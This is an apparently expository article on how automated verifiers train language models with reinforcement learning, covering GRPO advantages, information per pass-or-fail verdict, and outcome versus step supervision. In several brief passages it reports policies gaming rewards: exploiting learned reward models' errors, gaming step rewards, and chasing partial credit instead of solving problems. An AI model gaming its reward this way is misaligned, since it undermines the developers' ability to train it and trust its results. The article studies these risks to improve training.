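# Diagnostic feedback and fault localisation in automated verifiers that train language models

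## How a verifier's result becomes a training signal

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine how probable each next token is. After training a model on existing text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and a training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. An automated verifier is a program, or sometimes a second model, that produces the score by checking the model's output.

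A verifier returns at least a pass or fail. A compiler can also give the line where a program failed, and a proof checker can reject a particular inference. Researchers call such output diagnostic feedback when it shows where or why an attempt failed. Fault localisation is the narrower task of identifying the step, line or action that caused the failure. However, the most common training rule uses only one number per attempt, so a compiler's line number does not affect the weights unless someone changes the rule.

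### The training loop

A small arithmetic problem is enough to follow the procedure. A shop sells a jacket for 80, takes 25% off and adds 10% tax to the reduced price, and a customer buys three. The correct total is 198. Suppose a model answers like this:

1. The discount is 25% of 80, which is 20.
2. The reduced price is 80 − 20 = 60.
3. The tax is 10% of 60, which is 0.6.
4. The price with tax is 60 + 0.6 = 60.6.
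5. Three jackets cost 3 × 60.6 = 181.8.

The mistake is in step 3, since 10% of 60 is 6. The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is correct but uses the wrong number from step 3. Step 3 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong or does not follow from what comes before it.

The model being trained is called the policy, a distribution over outputs for a given prompt. The training program gives the policy the jacket prompt and samples several complete outputs, called rollouts. A verifier checks each rollout and returns an outcome reward, a single score for the whole rollout, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A training rule then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the policy's average on that prompt. The optimiser, the routine that updates the weights, makes the tokens in above-average rollouts more probable and those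 in below-average rollouts less so. The process then repeats with the updated policy and the next batch of prompts.

This arrangement is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training. Developers had previously used a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to predict which outputs people will like. The Tulu 3 recipe replaced it with a checking function that gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a model with 8 billion weights improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while one with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%.

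*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported a much larger effect. Its experimental model R1-Zero earned rewards for correct final results and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, with no constraint on how it reasoned. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. An outcome reward can evidently teach a great deal without information about individual steps, and any case for diagnostic feedback has to account for this.

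### Working out the advantage

R1-Zero used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a rule that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced a year earlier. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy should expect to do from each point in its output. GRPO drops this network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If the verifier gives rewards r₁ to r_G to a group of G rollouts, the advantage of rollout i is

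$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Say the policy attempts the jacket problem eight times and two rollouts reach 198. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, which also serves as an estimate of the pass rate, the probability that the verifier accepts a rollout for this prompt. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation in closed form: with k passes among G rollouts it is √(k(G − k))/G. Here that comes to √12/8, or 0.433. Each passing rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73. Each failing rollout, the one above included, gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Two large positive numbers balance six small negative ones, and the eight advantages sum to zero. (If all eight rollouts had scored alike, every advantage would have been zero.)

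For each token in each rollout, the optimiser multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the changing policy to its probability when it was sampled. It then adjusts the weights to raise the total of these products. To keep the change small, it clips the ratio, so that moving a token's probability further in the favoured direction no longer raises the total beyond a set margin. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. Group sizes vary between runs. DeepSeekMath used 64 rollouts per question, while R1-Zero used 16, with 32 questions and so 512 rollouts in each training step.

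Subtracting the mean is uncontroversial, because it reduces noise without changing the expected direction of the update. Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division gives questions unequal weight according to their difficulty, and the variant Dr. GRPO leaves it out. So does the recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model. Without the division, the jacket group's advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. Signs and proportions within the group stay the same, but the prompt's influence on the weights changes relative to other prompts. Published results for "GRPO" can come from either version, so comparisons between papers need some care.

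### The same number for every token

In the outcome version of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the rollout's advantage. The correct statement that 25% of 80 is 20 gets −0.58, and so does the false statement that 10% of 60 is 0.6. Credit assignment means determining how much each part of a rollout contributed to its result, and outcome-only GRPO does not do this within a single rollout.

Comparing rollouts across the group still assigns some credit to individual steps. Suppose all eight rollouts have the same length and identical steps 1 and 2. The tokens in those steps receive +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which sums to zero, so their probabilities don't change. If the rollouts diverge at step 3, with "6" in both passes and "0.6" in all the failures, the whole update applies to that choice. Real rollouts differ in wording and order from the first line, so the cancellation is only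 approximate and needs many samples. Meanwhile, correct steps in failing rollouts are penalised to some extent.

Giving every token in a rollout the same advantage becomes a worse approximation as rollouts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a rollout for a GSM8K-level problem at about 500 tokens and DeepSeek-R1's average on AIME 2025 at about 23,000. Rollouts can be much longer for agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a rollout fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter rollouts. The R1-Zero result fits this only in part, because the model's accuracy kept rising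 as its rollouts grew long.

Length also affects the penalty on each token. The original GRPO objective divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so a failing 600-token rollout receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a failing 60-token one does, even when the verifier gives both the same score. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies this as a bias and suggests that it may partly explain why responses grow longer during training.

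### Kinds of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, sorts verifiers by what they compare an output with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. The simplest checkers match strings, while better ones test whether two expressions are mathematically equal. For the jacket problem, an answer checker needs only the number 198.

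A test suite runs a program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with expected ones. The code verifier in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) passes a program only if it passes every test. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof written in a formal language only if each inference follows. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person must still check that the statement captures the intended problem.

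When no program can do the check, developers use a model as the judge. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses a small Llama model for several question-answering datasets. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs yes or no. The researchers withhold the policy's reasoning to avoid biasing the judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hybrid verifier that first runs tests and then uses a judge to assess style or safety.

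A process reward model (PRM) is a learned verifier that scores each step of a rollout. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM on about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. The PRM scores a whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step is enough to give the solution a low score. When it picked the best of many sampled solutions to each of a set of competition problems, its picks were correct 78.2% of the time, more often than those of a verifier trained only on final results. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the solution-writing model against the PRM, so the 78.2% measures only selection among finished solutions and is not evidence of what a policy would learn from the PRM.

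Step labels from people are expensive. *LeanPRM* (2026) recounts that later work estimated them by sampling continuations from a step and counting how many came out right. The LeanPRM method itself takes them from the Lean proof checker. Whatever the source of its labels, a PRM still only predicts correctness. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that this makes step rewards opaque and open to gaming, problems that RLVR had removed for final results, and proposes checking each step with a program instead. The DeepSeek-R1 team had a similar worry and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether these scored outcomes or steps, because in their experience a policy in large-scale training finds ways to exploit them.

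All of these verifiers make mistakes. They may accept a wrong output (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). For example, a checker that matches strings against "198" would produce a false negative by rejecting "198.00". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the two errors separate rates, because a verifier can be good at avoiding one and poor at avoiding the other, and the two may not do equal damage in training.

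Whether a verifier has made an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. Suppose another rollout takes the tax as 0.6, then writes 60 + 0.6 = 66, so that the two slips cancel out and it ends at the correct total of 198. The answer checker was right to accept this rollout if the aim is a correct total, but if the aim is valid reasoning, the result is a false positive and GRPO will make both slips more probable.

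### What a verifier can return

For the rollout that ends at 181.8, the possible results look like this:

| Form of result | Result for the jacket rollout | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0 | Which step went wrong |
| Partial score | 0.5, for meeting two of four equal criteria | Which criteria it missed |
| Step labels | Steps 1 and 2 correct, step 3 incorrect | What is wrong with step 3 |
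| Written message | "Step 3: 10% of 60 is 6, not 0.6." | How far to change each token's probability |

The partial score follows the pattern in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where a model judge marks each criterion of a rubric as met or unmet and the reward is a weighted total. The four criteria here are the right reduced price, the right tax, multiplication by three and the right total. A partial score fits into the GRPO formula without any change, but it can reward the mistake because it measures how good the rollout was without locating the failure. If the other five failures in the group earn 0 and this one earns 0.5, the group mean is 0.31 and this rollout's advantage is about +0.44. Every token in it then becomes more probable, including "0.6".

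Step labels show where the error is. Lightman and colleagues labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first incorrect one, so the table has no labels for steps 4 and 5. Other schemes could label those steps incorrect because their numbers are wrong, or correct because they follow from step 3.

Written messages vary more widely. In code, according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the denser training signal has usually come from unit tests and compiler diagnostics. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) shows one such message, which reports a division by zero, the line where it happened, and the last input the program ran on. Other messages contain much less information. If the policy had written a program for the jacket problem, a failing test might report only "expected 198, got 181.8",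 which gives the size of the discrepancy but doesn't identify the faulty line.

Neither labels nor messages fit the one-number formula. DeepSeekMath describes a variant for step scores, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones, so tokens in the same rollout can get different advantages. Hübotter and colleagues add the message to the policy's context and measure how this changes the probability of each token the policy had already written.

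A 0 for the jacket rollout carries little information, yet training on millions of such verdicts improved R1-Zero substantially. The answer checker cannot tell whether the fault lies in step 1 or step 3, and a verifier that does assign it to a step may be wrong. The training signal from a result also goes out of date as the policy changes. When two of eight attempts at the jacket problem pass, a failure has an advantage of −0.58; once the policy has improved to six in eight, the same rollout with the same verdict has an advantage of −1.73. Learned verifiers can also become outdated. DeepSeekMath raises the possibility that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy, and one version of its method keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs.

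## How much a pass-or-fail verdict can teach

A verdict is informative only when it could have gone either way. If the policy always passes or always fails a prompt, another verdict on that prompt adds nothing. The pass rate p therefore sets an easily calculated limit on how much a pass-or-fail result can contribute to training.

### The entropy of a verdict

In information theory, an event of probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits when it happens, so rare events carry more. A pass is worth log₂(1/p) bits and a failure log₂(1/(1 − p)). Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average per verdict, which is the verdict's entropy:

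$$h(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

A verdict carries an average of 1 bit when the pass rate p is 0.5, the highest average possible for a binary verdict. On the jacket problem, where two of eight rollouts passed, the average is about 0.81 bits. At p = 0.05, a pass carries 4.3 bits but happens about once in twenty attempts, and a fail carries 0.07 bits, so the average is about 0.29. At p = 0.001, the average is about 0.011 bits, so it takes nearly 90 verdicts to provide as much information as one at p = 0.5. The curve is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy passes 95% of the time is as uninformative as one it fails 95% of the time.

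Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, show where this quantity sits within the policy's total uncertainty about what it will write. A deterministic verifier's verdict follows from the output, so the entropy of the output Y for a prompt x splits exactly into three terms:

$$H(Y \mid x) = h(p) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{pass}, x) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{fail}, x)$$

Suppose the policy has eight equally likely outputs for the jacket problem and two of them pass. The entropy of its output is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The verdict accounts for 0.81 bits. Telling the two passing outputs apart takes 1 bit, but an output passes only a quarter of the time, so this adds 0.25. Telling the six failing outputs apart takes 2.58 bits, and an output fails three quarters of the time, so this adds 1.94. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which failure occurs, and an outcome reward gives every failure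 the same 0.

Yu and colleagues use the split to argue that a fall in total entropy during training is ambiguous, since the policy may be producing fewer kinds of mistakes or fewer alternative correct solutions. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with six training rules each and measured the average uncertainty over the next token, a related statistic that is easier to estimate. At the end of all twelve runs, this uncertainty was higher in failed rollouts than in successful ones. When they compared passes and failures on the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in ten of the twelve runs. They used one model family and one random seed, and the paired comparison had to leave out questions that the policy nearly always passed or nearly always failed.

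### Groups that all score alike

GRPO loses more than the entropy formula suggests, because it learns from differences within a group. If G independent rollouts each pass with probability p, the chance that they all score alike is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Bits per verdict | All 8 rollouts alike | All 16 rollouts alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 10% | 1% |
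| 0.05 | 0.29 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 99.2% | 98.4% |

When every rollout in a group receives the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, which is why *DSPO* (2025), which presents a method for training search agents, describes the normalised advantage as zero or undefined. Programs commonly add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero. The optimiser multiplies each token's contribution by the advantage, so the rewards from this group do not change the weights. If the objective includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, that penalty still affects the weights, but it does not depend on whether the answers were right.

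*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularised a remedy called dynamic sampling. The training program samples a group for each prompt, discards the groups in which all rollouts passed or all failed, and draws further prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. The DAPO researchers had noticed that the share of prompts with only correct rollouts kept growing as the policy improved. Each batch therefore contained fewer and fewer useful prompts, and its gradient became noisier. (Later sections return to how pass rates move during training.)

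Qwen2.5-32B trained with ordinary GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME. Four changes to the recipe raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. The team added the changes one after another, with dynamic sampling last, so the eight-point gain is its effect on top of the others and could differ in another recipe. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, concludes that dynamic sampling can give cleaner gradient estimates but doesn't guarantee better performance on the task, and that it uses substantially more compute.

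The number of extra rollouts needed depends on the pass rate. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.05, about one group of eight in three would be mixed, and the program would generate around 24 rollouts for every eight it kept. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) analyses a variant that keeps sampling one prompt until it has at least one pass and one failure. The expected number of rollouts is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1, which is 10.11 at p = 0.1 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001. The same paper warns that published "steps" for these methods count weight updates, and that the number of sampling steps is normally several times larger. This affects how to interpret DAPO's claim to have beaten an earlier DeepSeek result with half the training steps. The DAPO team argues that the few longest rollouts dominate generation time anyway, and reports that dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner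 in its test.

The policy also learns nothing from the groups that dynamic sampling discards. Prompts that it can't yet solve stay unsolved, while the computation goes to prompts of middling difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that even the rare correct rollouts on hard prompts are under-used, because the method amplifies the advantages of incorrect rollouts there more than those of correct ones. It proposes amplifying the correct ones directly. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops once a rollout passes. If none passes, it replaces one of the failures with a correct response saved from earlier in training. This creates a contrast in an all-fail group, but only for prompts that the policy has solved at least once.

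### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Rewards of 0 and 1 have a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 0.001 at a pass rate of 0.001. Variance is also defined for graded scores, so it is a more general measure of how far a verifier separates the outputs a policy produces. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that low variance makes learning slow, however accurate the reward is.

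Accuracy here means the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, regardless of the gap between their rewards. A reward model that gave every correct jacket rollout 0.501 and every wrong one 0.500 would be perfectly accurate, but its rewards would have almost no variance. The first theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so it rises tenfold if the variance falls by a factor of a thousand. Training slows because the gradient shrinks with the variance. The higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training.

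The second theorem rests on the fact that a reward model's accuracy doesn't determine its variance. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost entirely inaccurate one under which it rises fast. The accurate model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to produce, while the inaccurate one scores a single good output far above the rest and gets nearly all the other comparisons wrong. The third theorem is that the best reward model depends on the policy, because the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. For example, if two reward models each reward a different good output, a policy that sometimes produces only one of those outputs will learn quickly from the model that rewards it and hardly at all from the other.

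The proofs assume exact gradients, and the second and third theorems also assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. The results apply most directly to training rules that use rewards at their original scale. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the scores of 0.501 and 0.500 above would give the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0, although the division would not help when all the scores in a group are identical.

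Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used a strong existing reward model as the true reward, which let them measure accuracy exactly. They trained five reward models on different mixes of data and built a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores while keeping their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. The other five had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 but were only 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own outputs. The policy trained on the sixth gained true reward significantly more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the sixth model, which was deliberately built to combine perfect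 accuracy with low variance, and the researchers note that the relationship depends on which models are included. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models beat training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall as the policy began to exploit their errors.

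A second experiment paired several starting policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. High variance alone did not make a reward model effective. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

These experiments used models of human preference. Razin and colleagues leave automatic verifiers for future work, although their first theorem doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. A flawless answer checker on problems with a pass rate of 0.001 is like the sixth reward model, because it never makes a mistake but gives nearly everything the policy writes the same score. A checker that awarded partial credit would distinguish between failed answers and speed up learning, but the policy might learn to collect partial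 credit instead of solving the problems.

### One bit per episode

The same arithmetic leads to a broader argument about reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the model sees the correct next token at every position, whereas a pass-or-fail outcome reward gives it at most one bit at the end of each episode, which is a full rollout and may be thousands of tokens long.

In *bits per sample*, Dwarkesh Patel compares learning from the right answer with learning from a verdict when the answer is one token long. A model that gives the right token a probability of p gains log₂(1/p) bits when it sees that token, and on average at most h(p) bits, the binary entropy of p, when it only learns whether its guess was right. At p = 0.001 that is about 10 bits against 0.011. Anyone who knows the right answer can work out the verdict on any guess, so Patel's formulas shouldn't be taken literally where they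 put the verdict ahead, at p above 0.5. His main point concerns low pass rates. He reads the scaling laws of language models as implying that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. On that reading, a model spends most of its training at pass rates where verdicts carry almost no information, and reaches the useful range only at the very end.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) also accounts for episode length. Ord estimates that pre-training provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of its course, while a pass-or-fail verdict provides less than 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token reasoning episode and less than a millionth of a bit per token for a million-token agent episode. He calls these figures upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the information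 it receives. He also notes that graded scores can provide more information, and that much of what pre-training provides has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He expects the shortage of information to mainly limit breadth, with models becoming very good at the tasks they train on and improving less at others.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* provides some experimental support. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. If reinforcement learning delivers few bits, a tiny add-on should be able to hold them. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 competition problems with 32 rollouts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per rollout. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the add-on has about 3 million parameters, and it matched the results of training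 all 8 billion weights. By the same count, R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits in its entire run.

The experiment shows that the changes fit into a small space, as the argument predicts, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model learned. Later work made the changes much smaller. *TinyLoRA*, a method from Meta's FAIR laboratory, reportedly brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters, which hold 208 bits at 16 bits each. However, finding a small change may still require a large model. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that reinforcement learning under a tight parameter budget often gives poor results because the reward is sparse. Its researchers first train a model without the restriction, then transfer what it learned to a small add-on using feedback on every token.

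### Why so few bits can be enough

Outcome rewards clearly work, though the bit count alone suggests they barely should. Beren Millidge (2026) examines this puzzle in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a blog post he labels speculative. He observes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten steps. With R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step, ten steps deliver at most 5,120 bits.

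Millidge's explanation is that most of the bits in pre-training help to predict incidental words, so the gradients they produce are mostly noise for any particular task, whereas the verdict in reinforcement learning concerns only whether the task succeeded. A pre-trained model may have stopped improving at a task because this noise obscures the relevant part of the gradient, and reinforcement learning removes the noise. He compares this to lowering the learning rate late in pre-training, which also reduces noise and brings a sudden improvement.

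Millidge accepts the bit count itself and thinks it explains why reinforcement learning works only on models that are already strong. He argues that a few bits can improve a strong model slightly but could never teach a model a language from scratch. Developers therefore add a stage of "mid-training" on text that resembles the target tasks, so that the pass rate is reasonable before reinforcement learning begins. Patel had similarly conceded that the bits from rewards are fewer but more valuable, but argued that they are available only over a small part of the range of pass rates.

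One of Millidge's arguments is weaker than it looks. He notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning computes a loss on every token, and he concludes that the density of the signal isn't what matters. But the policy wrote those tokens itself, so the only outside information in them is the verifier's decision about which rollouts to keep. Since both methods start from the same verdicts, comparing them can't show whether well-targeted information helps more than a larger amount of information.

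The claim that the single bit is "all signal" also needs qualifying, because it assumes a perfectly specified reward, as Millidge says in a footnote. He acknowledges in another footnote that the signal may have high variance. Outcome-only GRPO has this problem because it applies the same bit to every token of a rollout.

### Bits received and bits that help

Random rewards separate the two quantities more clearly. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on rewards assigned by chance, which contain no information about which answers are correct. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pre-training with one from slightly later, after the start of mid-training. Both learned from identical stored rollouts with identical random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates each. With rollouts from the later checkpoint,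 the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 percentage points on synthetic arithmetic problems and the later one gained 13.7. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points.

Individual runs varied widely, and one raised the later checkpoint's accuracy from 13.5% to 80%. That figure should be read with caution, because picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses the correct answers. The average gains don't have this problem, and they show that accuracy can rise even when the verdicts contribute nothing, at least in a model that is close to being able to do the task.

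Mao and colleagues explain this by distinguishing information that is present from information that a model can use. The text of a maths problem already determines its answer, so in Shannon's sense the answer adds no information to the question. The model lacks the ability to compute the answer, and training can improve that ability by making existing skills easier to draw on. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) starts from the same premise, that delivered information need not be usable, and measures the gap between the two in verifier calls. Some of the gain in any run with real rewards may therefore come from the training process and the prompts, so crediting all of it to the verdicts would overstate their effect.

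The information in a verdict can also be of little use. A policy might always compute 198 for the jacket problem but put the answer in the required format only half the time. Its verdicts would have an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the maximum, but all of that information would be about formatting. The verdicts will teach the policy to format its answers but can't improve its arithmetic.

Diagnostic feedback can add many bits of information to pass-or-fail verdicts, but it can also be useful when it adds few. Suppose eight five-step rollouts all fail, and the first error is equally likely to be at any step. GRPO gets no signal from eight identical verdicts, while labels locating the first errors would carry log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits each, for a total of about 18.6. If all eight instead fail at step 3 because the policy always calculates 10% of 60 as 0.6, the labels become predictable after the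 first few and carry far fewer bits. But they point to a single mistake, and correcting it would fix every rollout in the group.

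## What final results reveal about individual steps

When the eight jacket rollouts differ only in how they calculate the tax, someone who knew no arithmetic could find the faulty step by comparing their verdicts. If this works in general, a training program can make up for missing step labels by collecting more final results. Researchers disagree about how many more it needs.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of supervision. In all three, the learner sees the full text of each rollout and its final result. Outcome supervision provides only these, process supervision adds a correctness label for every step, and partial supervision adds one at every kth step. With k = 2, the jacket rollout has labels at steps 2 and 4. If each label covers everything up to that point, the two labels narrow the fault down to step 3 or step 4.

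### When totals are nearly as good as step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner with a fixed set of n rollouts from an earlier policy. Each rollout has H steps, each step earns a reward, and the total lies between 0 and 1. Process supervision gives the learner the reward for each step, while outcome supervision gives it only the total.

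Their method looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. It then passes the rollouts, with these estimated rewards filled in, to any algorithm that needs step rewards. The main theorem limits how far the estimate Ĵ(π) of a policy's expected total can be from the true value J(π):

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

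Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C(π) measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states (the situations before a step) and actions, of how often π takes that action in that state to how often the earlier policy did.

The theorem is surprising because the obvious way to measure coverage is to compare how likely the new and earlier policies are to produce a whole rollout, and that ratio can be exponentially larger than the ratio for a single step. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions that lead to the same next state. The earlier policy chose each action half the time, and the new one chooses the first 90% of the time. The ratio is at most 1.8 for any single step, but it can reach 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, for a whole rollout. Process supervision usually needs only single-step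 coverage, and Jia and colleagues prove that the same is true of outcome supervision.

The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. An estimate might be far too high for one step and far too low for another, yet give the right total on every rollout in the data. A new policy might then combine steps whose errors don't cancel. The proof rules this out by looking at states where many rollouts meet. The rest of a rollout doesn't depend on how it reached such a state, so different beginnings occur with the same range of endings. If the accumulated error varied widely between beginnings, some combinations would have a large total error, which the fitting procedure would have penalised. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly constant at most of the states that appear often in the data. The exceptions are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most C(π) times as often.

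An accurate total doesn't identify the faulty step. If a learner's estimate is 0.3 too high for every step that enters some intermediate state and 0.3 too low for every step that leaves it, all the totals stay the same, so no number of final results could reveal the error. The learner can still rank policies correctly, which may be enough for training, but fault localisation requires correct estimates for individual steps.

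A result that holds "up to polynomial factors" can still allow a large difference in the number of rollouts needed. Jia and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm to work from total rewards and compared its guarantee with the original's. Without the cap on the total reward, the number of rollouts needed for a given accuracy grows as H⁵ with totals and as H² with step rewards, where H is the number of steps. The ratio, H³, is 125 for a five-step rollout and a million for a 100-step one. Even a factor of 125 would matter to a developer deciding whether to pay for step labels. But these are upper bounds, so the real difference could be much smaller, and the researchers leave open whether better analysis could remove it.

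Two further conditions limit what the theorem implies for language models. It covers only data collected in advance, whereas GRPO keeps sampling from a changing policy. It also works best when different rollouts reach the same state. If the state is the whole text so far, two different texts are never in the same state, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then reduces to coverage of whole rollouts. The exponential factor then returns for both process and outcome supervision, so the guarantee no longer helps in choosing between them. To benefit from the theorem, a learner would have to recognise when differently worded texts have reached the same point in the reasoning.

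### Advantages as step rewards

A second theorem applies when the training program can restart a policy partway through a rollout and measure how often it succeeds from there. A step's value is the probability that a specified policy reaches a correct result from that step. Its advantage is how much the step changes that probability.

The policy passes the jacket problem a quarter of the time, and in the simplified version only the tax step, step 3, affects the result. The probability of success stays at 0.25 through steps 1 and 2, then rises to 1 if step 3 gives "6" or falls to 0 if it gives "0.6". In a failing rollout the five steps have advantages of 0, 0, −0.25, 0 and 0, so the failure is attributed entirely to step 3. The advantages add up to the final result minus the starting pass rate.

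Jia and colleagues use the general form of this identity. If μ is the policy whose advantages serve as rewards, then the expected sum of those advantages under any policy π is J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy with the highest expected total advantage also has the best expected final results. This holds for any μ, even a poor one, as long as the advantage estimates are accurate.

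Using the step values themselves as rewards can fail, even when they are exact. In the paper's counterexample, the first action leads to state B or state C. The second action earns 1 or 0 in B, and 2/3 or 1/2 in C. The step values come from a policy that goes to B and always takes the worse second action. The table compares the best route through each state.

| Route | True reward | Sum of step values | Sum of advantages |
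|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained on step values would choose C and lose a third of the available reward. The mistake comes from counting the prospects at C twice, once when the policy arrives and again when it acts there. Either kind of reward needs extra rollouts from intermediate steps, so the program needs fewer human labels but must collect many more final results.

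### How the trace of an early step fades

Emadi asks how many final results it takes to tell whether step t was right or wrong. He defines states by meaning, so two sentences that give x as 5 in different words count as one state. Later steps make it harder to tell from the final result whether an earlier state was good or bad. In one of his examples, a rollout that is on track has a 70% chance of staying on track at the next step, a 20% chance of a minor error and a 10% chance of a fatal one. Even a rollout with a fatal error has a 10% chance of getting back on track. After enough steps, the final result depends little on which of these states the rollout was in at step t.

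The paper measures the difference between the two cases by χ²-divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. Let Δ² be the divergence just after step t, and suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction η of it. At most η^(H−t)Δ² is left in the final result. To keep the combined probability of a false alarm and a miss below ε, any test that uses only final results needs at least

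$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

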